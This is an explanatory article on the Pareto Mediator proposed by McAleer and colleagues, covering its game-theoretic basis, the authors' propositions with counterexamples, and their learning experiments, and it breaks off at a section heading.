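# The Pareto Mediator of Stephen McAleer and colleagues

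## What is a mediator, and what problem was the Pareto Mediator meant to solve?

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that chooses moves only for the players who delegate to it. The Pareto Mediator chooses moves to maximize those players' total payoff, provided that none of them ends up worse off than if nobody had delegated. Stephen McAleer, John Lanier, Michael Dennis, Pierre Baldi and Roy Fox proposed it in a June 2021 preprint, *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*. Dennis was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and the other four were at the University of California, Irvine.

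McAleer and colleagues had in mind software that makes decisions for people whose interests differ and sometimes clash. For example, many users of a restaurant app want the same table on the same evening. Some will go wherever the app sends them, and its designer has to decide where to send them, knowing that other people will go where they please. The main approach in the existing literature was to use the people who follow the app to punish those who don't. McAleer and colleagues thought this was a bad approach, for reasons that take a little game theory to explain.

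### The prisoner's dilemma

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which several players each pick an action and the result for each depends on what all of them picked. The number that measures how well a player did is the payoff. McAleer and colleagues use the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
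| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). So both players defect and get 1 point each. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is a pure equilibrium because neither player chooses at random.

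It is also a poor result. Social welfare, which here means the sum of the payoffs, is 2 when both defect and 4 when both cooperate. Moving from the first outcome to the second would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one player gains and nobody loses. A change can also raise social welfare without being a Pareto improvement. If only one of the defectors switches to cooperating, the total rises from 2 to 3, but that player's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Games like this one, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, are general-sum games.

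### Handing over the move

In the mediated game, each player submits an action, as in the original game, and chooses whether to delegate to the mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives each player four options: cooperate or defect, each marked + for delegating or - for keeping the action. The mediator receives all the submissions, replaces the delegating players' actions with those its rule prescribes, and leaves the rest unchanged. If one player submits "defect +" and the other "cooperate -", the mediator may change the first player's defection to cooperation, but it can't change the second player's action.

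The mediator acts for the players who sign up, rather than just advising them. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) point out in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a player cannot pretend to sign up and then do something else. A player who wants to act independently has to refuse the mediator.

An adviser is much weaker than a mediator. The economist Robert Aumann studied advisers who privately recommend an action to each player, which the player may ignore. If nobody gains by ignoring the advice while the others follow it, the result is a correlated equilibrium. Such advice achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. If the adviser tells both players to cooperate, each does better by defecting, because the other player's action stays the same either way.

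*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives a starker example. Two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, both get nothing. Each player does better by fighting whatever the other does, so in the only correlated equilibrium both fight and get 2 each. If an arrangement could bind them to let a fair coin decide which one fights, each would get 5 on average. A mediator can support outcomes of this kind because what it does for one player can depend on whether the other has signed up, so it can respond if either player leaves.

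The other extreme is a central planner, who chooses for everybody. In a mediated game, this would be a mediator to whom all players must delegate. A planner who knows the payoffs can impose the outcome with the highest total payoff, even if some players would rather leave. The mediator can act only for the players who choose to delegate.

### Where the idea came from

The first theory that McAleer and colleagues build on had no third party. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) had each player submit a computer program that could read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both players cooperate and get 2. If one player submitted a different program instead, the other's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most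 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players play only once and can't retaliate in later rounds.

Tennenholtz then generalised the trick. Each player has a lowest payoff that the others can force on them, even when that player responds as well as possible. Any combination of independent strategies, random ones included, that gives every player at least this minimum can be made an equilibrium by some set of programs, because each program punishes any single player who submits a different program from the one expected. However, the programs are compared literally, so two players who both mean to cooperate will defect on each other if their programs differ by a stray space.

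Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, instead used a trusted third party, or mediator, in a theory they first presented in 2006. They wanted equilibria that are stable against groups of players as well as individuals. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player gains by abandoning mutual defection alone, but both gain if they switch to cooperation together. In a strong equilibrium, no group can change its strategies together so that every member gains. Such equilibria rarely exist, but a mediator can create one. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) describes a mediator that cooperates on behalf of both players if both accept its services, and defects on behalf of a player who accepts alone. Once both have accepted, neither gains by leaving alone, and they can't both gain by leaving together.

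The positive results are strongest for symmetric games, where everyone faces the same choices and the same payoffs. Ivanov and colleagues summarise the theory as showing that, in these games, some mediator always makes unanimous delegation an equilibrium with the highest possible social welfare, and players only have to tell it that they agree to delegate. Protection against groups that deviate together is harder to get. Tennenholtz reports that, with n players, a mediator can protect the highest total payoff against groups of up to k members whenever k! (the product of the whole numbers up to k) divides n. He gives the example of Israel's parliament, which has 120 members, or 5!, and so would be safe against conspiracies of five.

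Kalai and colleagues arrived at a related theory independently. In their model, each player may choose a commitment device, which picks the player's action based on the opponent's device. One of their examples is a divorce in which each side can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. Hiring the flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other side does, and is sometimes better. They also prove that in any finite two-player game, with a rich enough set of devices, every achievable pair of payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome if it gives each player at least what the opponent cannot prevent them from getting. This includes the coin-toss outcomes that Tennenholtz's result leaves out.

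They also required commitment to be voluntary, meaning that a player must be able to play the original game without committing, and that the opponent's device must not react to the action an uncommitted player has picked. The mediated game of McAleer and colleagues keeps the first condition but drops the second. Its mediator receives every player's action, including those of players who chose not to delegate, and can base its response on them.

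### The Punishing Mediator

McAleer and colleagues use the name Punishing Mediator for a rule they trace to program equilibrium, the commitment folk theorem and *Routing Mediators* (2007), Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's study of mediators with different amounts of information. If all players delegate, the mediator picks the actions with the highest total payoff. If any player doesn't delegate, the mediator picks actions for those who do that minimize the payoff of those who don't, regardless of what the delegating players receive.

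In the prisoner's dilemma this works very well. The rule ignores the action that a delegating player submitted, so "cooperate +" and "defect +" come to the same thing, and the mediated game has three distinct options:

| | Delegate | Cooperate - | Defect - |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate -** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect -** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating does at least as well as defecting whatever the other player does, and better if the other player also delegates. If both delegate, neither gains by leaving, because a player who leaves gets 1 or 0 instead of 2. Mutual defection outside the mediator is also an equilibrium, since a player who switches to delegating alone still gets 1.

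More generally, full delegation is stable if the mediator's chosen outcome gives every player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves with everyone else working against them. This condition can fail in the fight-or-relinquish game, where the highest total payoff is 10 and one player gets all of it. If the mediator always picks the same loser, that player will stop delegating, because fighting guarantees 2. If the mediator picks the loser by tossing a coin, both players expect 5 and keep delegating.

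The prisoner's dilemma is, however, an unusually easy case. Defecting both hurts the other player most and gives the defector the highest payoff, so a player loses nothing by punishing. This isn't true of most games. For example, in a congestion game that Tennenholtz describes for another purpose, two people each choose between a fast service provider, worth 6 to someone who has it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. If they choose the same provider, each gets half its value.

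Apply the Punishing Mediator's rule to this game. If both people delegate, it sends them to different providers, for a total of 10, or 5 each on average if a coin decides who gets the fast one. If one of them leaves, it sends the other to the same provider, and the one who left gets 3 at most. So full delegation is again stable. (Knowing the holdout's choice helps here. A mediator without that knowledge would have to guess, and even with the best possible mixture of guesses the holdout could expect 3.6.)

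But suppose the other person has stayed out and picked the slow provider. Someone acting alone would take the fast provider and get 6. The mediator instead sends its client to the slow one to cut the holdout's payoff from 4 to 2, and the client also gets 2, four points less than by acting alone. If the holdout picks the fast provider, the client gets 3 instead of the 4 available from the slow one. So if two people have both stayed out and picked different providers, neither has a reason to sign up, because whoever did would get less. If holdouts pick a provider at random, delegating beats simply taking the fast one only when the other person delegates more than half the time.

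McAleer and colleagues accept that the Punishing Mediator can do well once everyone has delegated. They object to what happens before then, while players are still learning by trial and error which actions work best for them. Earlier theorists mostly studied which outcomes would hold once players had reached them, and gave much less attention to how players would get there. Kalai and colleagues concede that their equilibria "require a high degree of coordination", because there are so many to choose from.

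The problem gets worse as the number of players grows. If ten players each delegate half the time, independently of one another, all ten will delegate in only about one round in a thousand. In nearly all the other rounds, the mediator uses the players who delegated to punish those who didn't. A player may well learn from this that delegating is a mistake, and then the players never reach the stable outcome that was supposed to justify the punishment. How often this happens depends on the game and on how the players learn, so it has to be measured by experiment.

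The policy would look odd in the restaurant case. Restaurants have limited room, so the app could hurt diners who ignore it by filling the places they have chosen, but it could only send its own users there. If even one person booked independently, the app would try to make that person worse off instead of finding good tables for everyone else.

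## How does the Pareto Mediator choose, and what does it guarantee?

The Pareto Mediator makes no attempt to punish players who stay out. McAleer and colleagues define its rule in a way that comes down to four steps:

1. Work out what each delegating player would get if everyone played the action they submitted. This payoff is the player's floor.
2. Hold fixed the actions of the players who did not delegate.
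3. Go through the combinations of actions open to the delegating players, and discard any that would take one of them below their floor.
4. From the combinations that remain, play the one with the highest total payoff for the delegating players.

If fewer than two players delegate, the mediator changes nothing.

In symbols, let s be the submitted actions, s′ the actions finally played, uᵢ the payoff of player i, and G the group of players who delegate. The mediator solves this problem:

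> Choose s′ to maximize the sum of uᵢ(s′) over all i in G,
> subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every i in G,
> and s′ⱼ = sⱼ for every j outside G.

The submitted actions always satisfy these conditions, so the problem always has a solution, and at worst the mediator plays those actions unchanged. Only the delegating players' payoffs appear in the formula, so the mediator needs to know the other players' actions but not their payoffs. A Punishing Mediator needs those payoffs too, to work out what would hurt the other players most. The number of combinations of actions grows very quickly with the number of players, so McAleer and colleagues also allow approximate solutions.

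### The prisoner's dilemma again

With the payoffs used earlier, the mediated game looks like this (C and D stand for "cooperate" and "defect"):

| | C- | D- | C+ | D+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C-** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D-** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **C+** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D+** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | **2, 2** |

The mediator changes only the bottom right entry. If both players submit "defect" and delegate, each has a floor of 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and has the highest total, so the mediator cooperates for both. This is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to any of the other three options gets 1 or 0. It is also a strong equilibrium, because no outcome gives both players more than 2.

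But if one player submits "defect +" and the other "cooperate +", their floors are 3 and 0. The only outcome that gives the first player 3 is the one the players already submitted, so the mediator must keep it. The player who offered to cooperate gets 0, even though both players delegated and the mediator could have had them both cooperate.

The sensible choice is therefore to submit "defect" and delegate. This option, "defect +", is never worse than any other, and it leads to cooperation when both players choose it. A delegating player's submitted action made no difference under the Punishing Mediator, but here it works as a bargaining position because it helps set both players' floors. A player therefore benefits from submitting an action that would be good for itself and bad for the other player.

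In the prisoner's dilemma this is also the safe thing to do, but not in every game. In the earlier game with a fast service provider worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, two people who both submit "fast +" each have a floor of 3, because they would have to share. The mediator sends them to different providers, and each gets 5 on average if a coin decides who goes where. Someone who submits "slow +" against "fast +" gets only 4, because the other person's floor is then 6. But submitting "fast +" is risky when the other person may not delegate. If they have chosen the fast provider without delegating, "fast +" yields 3, one less than "slow +" would have.

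Mutual defection without the mediator is also an equilibrium, because delegating alone changes nothing if the other player keeps "defect -". But a player loses nothing by switching from "defect -" to "defect +", and gains if the other player does the same. In *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that everyone defecting and refusing to delegate is also an equilibrium with the mediators they study.

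### With two players, delegating is never a mistake

Proposition 1 of McAleer and colleagues is that, in two-player games, delegating an action weakly dominates playing it oneself. The proof is short. Fix the action you submit and consider what the other player might do:

- If the other player doesn't delegate, at most one player delegates. The mediator does nothing, and you get the same payoff either way.
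- If the other player delegates and you don't, the mediator again does nothing, and you get the payoff from the submitted actions. If you delegate as well, that payoff is your floor, so you get at least as much.

This argument requires only that the mediator's solution meet the floors, so it holds even if the solution is approximate.

Weak dominance also requires delegating to be better in at least one case, and whether it is depends on the action. In the table above, delegating "defect" can help, but delegating "cooperate" never does, because the rows for "cooperate +" and "cooperate -" are identical. The comparison is only between delegating an action and playing that same action without delegating. A player who switches from "defect -" to "cooperate +" can end up worse off.

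*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) reaches a similar result without a mediator. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would otherwise have played. As in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, the players submit programs that can read each other's code, but each program also has a default way of playing and a rule for renegotiating bad outcomes. If the two rules pick the same improvement on the default outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they play their defaults, so the default outcome serves the same purpose as the mediator's floor.

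A player might refuse to renegotiate for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players will still prefer some program that renegotiates if they are certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and if they choose renegotiation when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. The mediated game doesn't need an assumption about punishment because both players submit their choices at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's decision to delegate.

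### Do the equilibria get better?

Proposition 1 compares two choices for one player while the other player's choice stays the same. But the mediator may also change the other player's choice, so McAleer and colleagues need a second result to show that the players end up better off. By Proposition 2, any pure equilibrium in which both players delegate has at least as high a total payoff as any pure equilibrium of the original two-player game. McAleer and colleagues imagine players who keep switching to their best reply. If the switching stops, the players have reached a pure equilibrium. Proposition 1 suggests that both will often be delegating by then, and if they are, Proposition 2 guarantees a total payoff at least as high as they could have reached by the same process without the mediator.

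Proposition 2 holds in the prisoner's dilemma, where the totals are 4 and 2, but it is false in general. The following game, which is not from the paper, is a counterexample:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 2 | 3, 6 | 19, 1 |

Without a mediator, both playing B is an equilibrium, with a total payoff of 9. Row would get 0 by switching to A, and Column would get 2 by switching to A or 1 by switching to C.

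Now suppose that both players submit "A +". Their floors are 4 and 4, and no other outcome gives both of them that much, so they get 4 each, a total of 8. Neither player gains by switching:

- If Row switches to "B +", the floors become 0 and 2. The outcome (19, 1) would take Column below 2, so the mediator picks (3, 6), and Row gets 3.
- If Column switches to "B +" or "C +", both floors become 0. The mediator picks (19, 1), which has the highest total in the game, and Column gets 1.
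- A player who switches to another action without delegating gets 0. A player who keeps A without delegating still gets 4.

So both players submitting "A +" is an equilibrium of the mediated game, and its total is lower than that of an equilibrium in the original game. The total of 9 occurs only in equilibria where Column doesn't delegate. If both players submit "B +", Row can switch to "A +" and get 19.

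The mistake is in the appendix, where McAleer and colleagues consider what happens if one player switches from the mediated equilibrium to their part of the original equilibrium. In this game, the submitted actions would then yield (0, 2) or (0, 0), and both players would prefer (3, 6) to either. McAleer and colleagues conclude, "by definition of how we create the new game", that the mediator's choice must be at least as good for each player as (3, 6). But it follows only that (3, 6) is available to the mediator, so the outcome it picks must have payoffs totaling at least 9. The outcome (19, 1) meets that condition but leaves Column with 1 instead of 6.

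They also infer from Proposition 2 that every pure equilibrium of the mediated game has a higher total than the worst pure equilibrium of the original. Mutual defection without delegating already shows that "higher" should be "at least as high". Even the weaker version fails in a slightly larger game:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 2 | 2, 7 | 19, 1 | 0, 0 |
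| **C** | 4, 2 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The only pure equilibrium of the original game is for both players to play B, which gives a total payoff of 9. If both submit "A +", their floors are 3, and the mediator picks (4, 4), for a total of 8. This is also an equilibrium, because Row can get at most 4 by switching, and Column at most 3.

A weaker guarantee does hold for two-player mediated games. In any pure equilibrium, each player gets at least as much as they would have earned in the original game by playing their best reply to the other's submitted action, because they could always refuse to delegate and play that reply. The counterexamples are contrived and don't show that the mediator often lowers welfare. But the theory can't rule that out, so the case for the mediator depends on how it performs in experiments.

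### Why better outcomes can lead to worse equilibria

The mediator improves each entry in the table separately, and this can change which action a player wants to submit. A game from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, shows how. It is a version of Chicken, in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves, and both suffer badly if both dare. Column also has the option to concede:

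| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Column never wants to concede, because swerving always gives a higher payoff. The original game has two pure equilibria, and in each one player dares and the other swerves.

If both players delegate to a Pareto Mediator, the only entry that changes is the crash. Their floors there are -9, so the mediator picks the outcome with the highest total, (8, 0), which is much better for both of them. But if Column delegates, Row no longer has any reason to swerve, since daring now earns 8 if Column dares and 5 if Column swerves. Column's best reply is to swerve and take 1. The equilibrium in which Column gets 5 disappears, and Column can restore it only by refusing to delegate. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which takes Row's choice as given, but Column would benefit from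 being known in advance as someone who never delegates.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by requiring the improved game to have the same strategic structure as the original, once the players have ruled out options like conceding. In this example, the players agree beforehand on actions and payments that turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Each player's payoff from the crash rises from -9 to -2, the payoff of 1 becomes 3, the payoff of 3 becomes 4, and the payoff of 5 stays the same. Each player still ranks the outcomes in the same order, so both can expect to play as they would have anyway, with results that are at least as good. The Pareto Mediator's rule does not require the improved game to keep the original's strategic structure.

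### What changes with three players

McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that Proposition 1 doesn't extend to larger games, where "not delegating may sometimes weakly dominate delegating". They don't give an example, but a simple three-player game shows how this can happen.

Each of three players either keeps their money or contributes to a common fund. A contribution costs the contributor 1 and pays 0.8 to everyone, including the contributor. Contributing therefore loses a player 0.2 whatever the others do, but if all three contribute, each gains 3 × 0.8 - 1 = 1.4. Suppose all three submit "keep", so each has a floor of 0.

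If all three delegate, the mediator contributes for everyone, and each gets 1.4. If one of them stays out, the mediator still contributes for the other two, because each then gets 2 × 0.8 - 1 = 0.6, which is above their floor. The outsider gets 1.6 without contributing. Full delegation is therefore unstable, because each player can gain 0.2 by staying out. No combination of submitted actions makes it stable in this game.

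The players can settle with two of them delegating and one staying out. Neither of the two wants to leave, because the mediator would then stop acting and they would get 0. The total is 2.8, well short of the 4.2 they could have had. Neither choice dominates the other here, because joining is better if exactly one of the others has delegated and staying out is better if both have.

The floor protects a player against doing worse than if nobody had delegated, but not against doing worse than if they alone had stayed out. With two players, these cases are the same, because the mediator stops acting for one player when the other leaves. With three, it keeps acting for the remaining two, and the player who left may benefit from what it does.

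Ivanov and colleagues describe the same problem in a similar game, where a fund doubles the contributions and divides them equally among three players. If a mediator maximizes the total payoff of those who delegate, two players end up delegating and get 1/3 each, while the third stays out and gets 4/3. Ivanov and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a mediator, each of which must hold on average. Players who delegate should get at least as much as they would by staying out, and players who stay out should get no more than they would by delegating. The Pareto Mediator meets both conditions when there are two players, but with more players the floor doesn't guarantee either.

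The Punishing Mediator does better in the three-player game because it makes full delegation stable. If one player stays out and contributes nothing, the mediator contributes nothing for the other two, so the outsider gets 0 instead of 1.6. A mediator doesn't have to do as much harm as possible to achieve this. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full delegation is an equilibrium under a mediator that plays a better outcome for everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise plays an equilibrium of the original game. In the contribution game, such a mediator would also contribute nothing until all three players had delegated. It would never take its clients below their floor of 0, but two players who delegated without the third would each miss out on the 0.6 that the Pareto Mediator would have earned them.

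## What did the experiments show?

McAleer and colleagues ran four experiments in which simulated players learned from their payoffs, covering the learning period that the older theory mostly left out. They compared play with a Pareto Mediator, with a Punishing Mediator and with no mediator. The results appear mostly as curves, with few numbers in the text, so readers can usually tell which mediator did better but not by how much.

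### Random games and a matching game

The first experiment used games in which every payoff was a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The games were small enough for the mediators to find exact solutions.

The players were epsilon-greedy learners, a very simple kind of learner. Each one keeps a running average of what every option has earned. It usually picks the option with the best average, but with a small probability, called epsilon, it picks at random in case another option has become better. An action with + and the same action with - are separate options, so a player learns whether to delegate in the same way as it learns what to play. It doesn't need to know the mediator's rule or think about the other players.

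With two players and two actions each, the two mediators can do equally well. As the games grow, the Punishing Mediator falls behind.

Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose two players with two actions each haven't learned anything yet and choose at random. Without a mediator, their total payoff averages 1. With a Punishing Mediator, there are three cases:

- Both delegate a quarter of the time. They then get the best total in the table, which averages about 1.42.
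- Exactly one delegates half the time. The holdout gets the lower of two random payoffs, which averages 1/3, and the delegating player gets 1/2 on average, for a total of about 0.83.
- Neither delegates a quarter of the time, and the total averages 1.

The overall average is about 1.02, so the gains from unanimity slightly outweigh the losses from the punishments. With three players, all three delegate only an eighth of the time, and the mediator punishes somebody three quarters of the time. The average total drops from 1.5 without a mediator to about 1.4 with one.

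The Pareto Mediator never lowers the total payoff of the players who delegate to it, and in a random game its changes help the other players as often as they hurt them. It is also more likely to find an improvement when players have more actions. If two players delegate randomly chosen actions, the chance that some other outcome is better for both is 48% with two actions each and 95% with ten. These figures apply only to the start of learning, but early payoffs influence whether a player keeps delegating.

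The second experiment used a matching game, and here the Pareto Mediator's advantage grew with the number of agents, which fits the same explanation.

### Restaurant reservations

The third experiment was a version of the restaurant app. McAleer and colleagues took reviews of Massachusetts restaurants from the website Yelp, keeping only those by people who had written at least five. They used the reviews to build a simple recommender system, which uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how much a person will like a restaurant. The game had 300 restaurants, each with a randomly chosen capacity of 1 to 10.

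A mediator can't check every combination in a game of this size, since even 20 diners could choose among 300 restaurants in more than 10⁴⁹ ways. McAleer and colleagues therefore treated the mediator's task as an assignment problem, which standard algorithms can solve quickly. Each delegating diner gets one of the available places, and the goal is to maximize the total value. The solution only approximates the Pareto Mediator's rule, and they conjecture that a better approximation alone would improve the mediator's performance.

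McAleer and colleagues ran the game with two settings of α, a number that controls how much of a diner's taste the recommender's predictions leave out. A diner's true payoff is the predicted value plus α times a private value that isn't available to the recommender.

With α = 0, the predictions are exactly right. The Pareto Mediator achieved a higher total payoff than the Punishing Mediator or no mediator. It did nearly as well as a central planner who assigns every diner to a restaurant, even though its diners were free to refuse.

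With α = 2, private tastes matter more than the predictions. The Pareto Mediator still did better than the Punishing Mediator and the unmediated game, and now it did much better than the central planner. The planner relies on the same faulty predictions, but its diners have to go where it sends them.

This planner is a weak baseline because it gets no input from people about what they want. A planner that let diners veto their assignments would presumably do better. The result shows that forcing people to follow bad predictions is worse than letting them refuse, but it doesn't show that a voluntary mediator is better than every kind of central planning.

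### How diners escape wrong predictions

The floor can't protect diners here, because the mediator calculates it from the predicted values. Consider one of several diners who delegate, and suppose that both of these restaurants have room:

| | Predicted value | Private value | True payoff (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restaurant the diner chose** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| **Another restaurant** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

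The mediator sets the diner's floor at 0.6, and the other restaurant is worth 0.7. Moving the diner loses them 1.5, even though the move satisfies the rule and has an apparent gain of 0.1.

The ability to stop delegating protects the diner. A diner who chooses the first restaurant earns 0.9 when delegating and 2.4 when not, so one who has tried both will learn to stop delegating. Diners whose tastes the recommender predicts well can keep delegating and benefit, which explains how the total can stay above the unmediated level even when many predictions are wrong.

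This protection starts only after the diner has had some bad evenings with the mediator and has tried the same restaurant without it for comparison. A simulated diner can do this thousands of times, but someone who eats out once a month might take years to notice a small loss.

According to the abstract, performance with an incorrect model "gracefully degrades to the pre-intervention level". In the experiment, however, the total at α = 2 was still higher than without a mediator. The abstract's wording fits a more extreme case, in which the predictions are so bad that everyone learns to stay out and only the original game remains. McAleer and colleagues tested only two values of α, so their results don't show a decline to that level.

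The rule also doesn't guarantee that performance will stop falling there. Epsilon-greedy learners never stop experimenting, so they would still delegate occasionally and get lower payoffs as a result. A diner who has left the mediator can also lose out if it sends other people to the restaurant that the diner wants, because the rule guarantees no minimum payoff to those who don't delegate.

### Cleanup

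In the first three experiments, agents make a single choice over and over. The fourth uses Cleanup, a video game in which two agents move around a grid containing apples and a river. Agents earn reward by eating apples. Waste keeps appearing in the river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly new apples grow. Cleaning the river therefore helps both agents, but an agent can't eat apples while it cleans. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, which reduces the target's reward.

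Each agent learned separately with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that gradually adjusts a neural network toward behavior that has earned more reward. At the first step of each episode, an agent could delegate all its remaining moves to the mediator.

McAleer and colleagues trained the mediators' policies in advance. If both agents delegated, either mediator had them play a cooperative policy trained to maximize their total reward. If only one delegated, the Pareto Mediator let both agents play their own policies, while the Punishing Mediator made the delegating agent play a policy trained to minimize the other agent's reward.

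The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator 100% of the time. Both the average reward and the worse-off agent's reward were much higher than in the original game. The agents never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator. Their average reward was about the same as in the original game, but the worse-off agent got much less.

McAleer and colleagues explain that when an agent tried delegating to the Punishing Mediator, the other agent usually was not delegating. One agent then spent the episode punishing the other, and both got low rewards. In Cleanup, unlike in a random game, an agent that spends its time hurting the other collects fewer apples. The cooperative policy was available under both mediators, so the agents' failure to reach it with the Punishing Mediator is good evidence that punishment can hinder learning.

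### The Cleanup mediator had no floor

Strictly speaking, the mediator in Cleanup was not a Pareto Mediator, because McAleer and colleagues trained its cooperative policy to maximize the total reward without guaranteeing either agent a minimum. Such a policy could have one agent only clean the river while the other eats. The worse-off agent's reward went up, so this doesn't seem to have been a serious problem.

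Ivanov and colleagues show how a mediator trained to maximize its clients' total payoff can fail. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player has an extra option, "sacrifice", that gives the first player 5 and the second player nothing. The mediator learned to sacrifice the second player, since 5 exceeds the total of 4 from mutual cooperation. The second player then delegated only 0.2% of the time, and both players ended up defecting.

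An explicit floor would have prevented this. If both players submit "defect" and delegate, each has a floor of 1, so a true Pareto Mediator can't choose the sacrifice and has to choose mutual cooperation. Ivanov and colleagues instead trained a second mediator to make delegating worthwhile for each player on average. It chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and sacrificed the second player about 40% of the time. Both players delegated more than 98% of the time, and the total payoff was about 4.35. The Pareto Mediator's total is lower, at 4, because it can't let the second player lose in some rounds in exchange for a high enough average payoff.

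### Would it work with more than two agents?

Of the four games, only Cleanup was built around a shared resource that one agent can maintain for everyone's benefit. But it had only two agents, so it couldn't test the problem that arose in the three-player contribution game, where each player gains by not delegating when the others do.

Ivanov and colleagues tested larger groups in games of that kind. They compared a mediator that maximizes its clients' total payoff with one trained to meet their two conditions as well. Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1:

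| Players | Delegation, total payoff only | Reward | Delegation, with both conditions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 66% | 0.65 | 92% | 0.89 |
| **10** | 16% | 0.01 | 96% | 0.83 |
| **25** | 12% | 0.01 | 93% | 0.82 |

With 10 or 25 players, cooperation collapsed under the simpler mediator. Each player received only 0.2 for every unit anyone contributed, so contributors gained only if there were at least six of them, and that many players rarely delegated to the mediator.

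A floor wouldn't have helped here, because a Pareto Mediator would make the same choices as one that just maximizes the total. If everyone submits "keep", each player's floor is 0, and whenever contributing raises the clients' total, it also leaves each of them above 0. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator was itself still learning, which may have worsened the results, but those results are a reason to doubt that the success in Cleanup would carry over to ten agents. The restaurant game had many players, but diners mainly need to avoid crowding one another, so it doesn't show whether the Cleanup result would carry over.

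The length of the commitment may also have helped in Cleanup. Ivanov and colleagues tested a simpler mediator in a ten-round version of the three-player game, in which contributions can make everyone's wealth grow from round to round. When players could join or leave the mediator every round, they delegated 67% of the time and the reward was 0.15, compared with 99% and 0.96 when they had to decide once for the whole game. A player deciding for a single round can gain by letting the others contribute, but over ten rounds a player gains more if all three contribute. As future work, McAleer and colleagues suggest letting agents delegate partway through a game, but frequent chances to leave could make cooperation harder to sustain.

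### A harsh rival and simulated people

The Punishing Mediator was the only other mediator in the comparison, and its restaurant version was especially crude. If even one diner chose not to delegate, it sent all the delegating diners to a single restaurant that a non-delegating diner had chosen. No restaurant had room for more than ten people, so if fifty diners delegated, at least forty of them would go without a table. Non-delegating diners who had chosen other restaurants would not be punished.

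The Pareto Mediator unsurprisingly did better than this. A more demanding comparison would have been the milder mediator that Tewolde and colleagues analyze, which cooperates only when everyone delegates. The comparison with the unmediated game is more informative, because it shows whether having the mediator is better than having none.

No humans took part in the experiments, although real people wrote the Yelp reviews. People might refuse to delegate because they distrust the app or like choosing for themselves, or they might delegate out of habit even when it doesn't benefit them. Later researchers have tested mediators with language models, but language models are not a substitute for diners either.

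Repeating the experiments should take little computing power, since McAleer and colleagues ran them all on one graphics card and eight processor cores. They promised to release the code and data with the "final version" of the paper, but no such version seems to have appeared. In February 2026 the preprint's public listing still showed only the original version from June 2021, with no link to any code. DBLP's *Stephen McAleer*, a page in a computer science bibliography last updated in August 2025, lists the paper only as a preprint. Without the code, anyone checking the results has to rebuild the experiments from the paper's descriptions.

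## Does opting in preserve autonomy, and what has later work on cooperation found?

McAleer and colleagues use "autonomy" narrowly, to mean that nobody has to delegate and that the mediator can't change the move of anyone who doesn't. They connect their work to cooperative AI, a research agenda for using AI to help people cooperate with machines and with each other, which Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). McAleer and colleagues want to contribute a way of coordinating people that leaves them free to refuse. They also argue that central planning concentrates power, which makes the whole system vulnerable to malicious attacks.

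A Punishing Mediator also preserves autonomy in this sense, because it never changes the action of a player who stays out. Unlike the Punishing Mediator, the Pareto Mediator isn't designed to hurt players who refuse, but it protects only those who delegate from ending up worse off.

### What can happen to people who stay out

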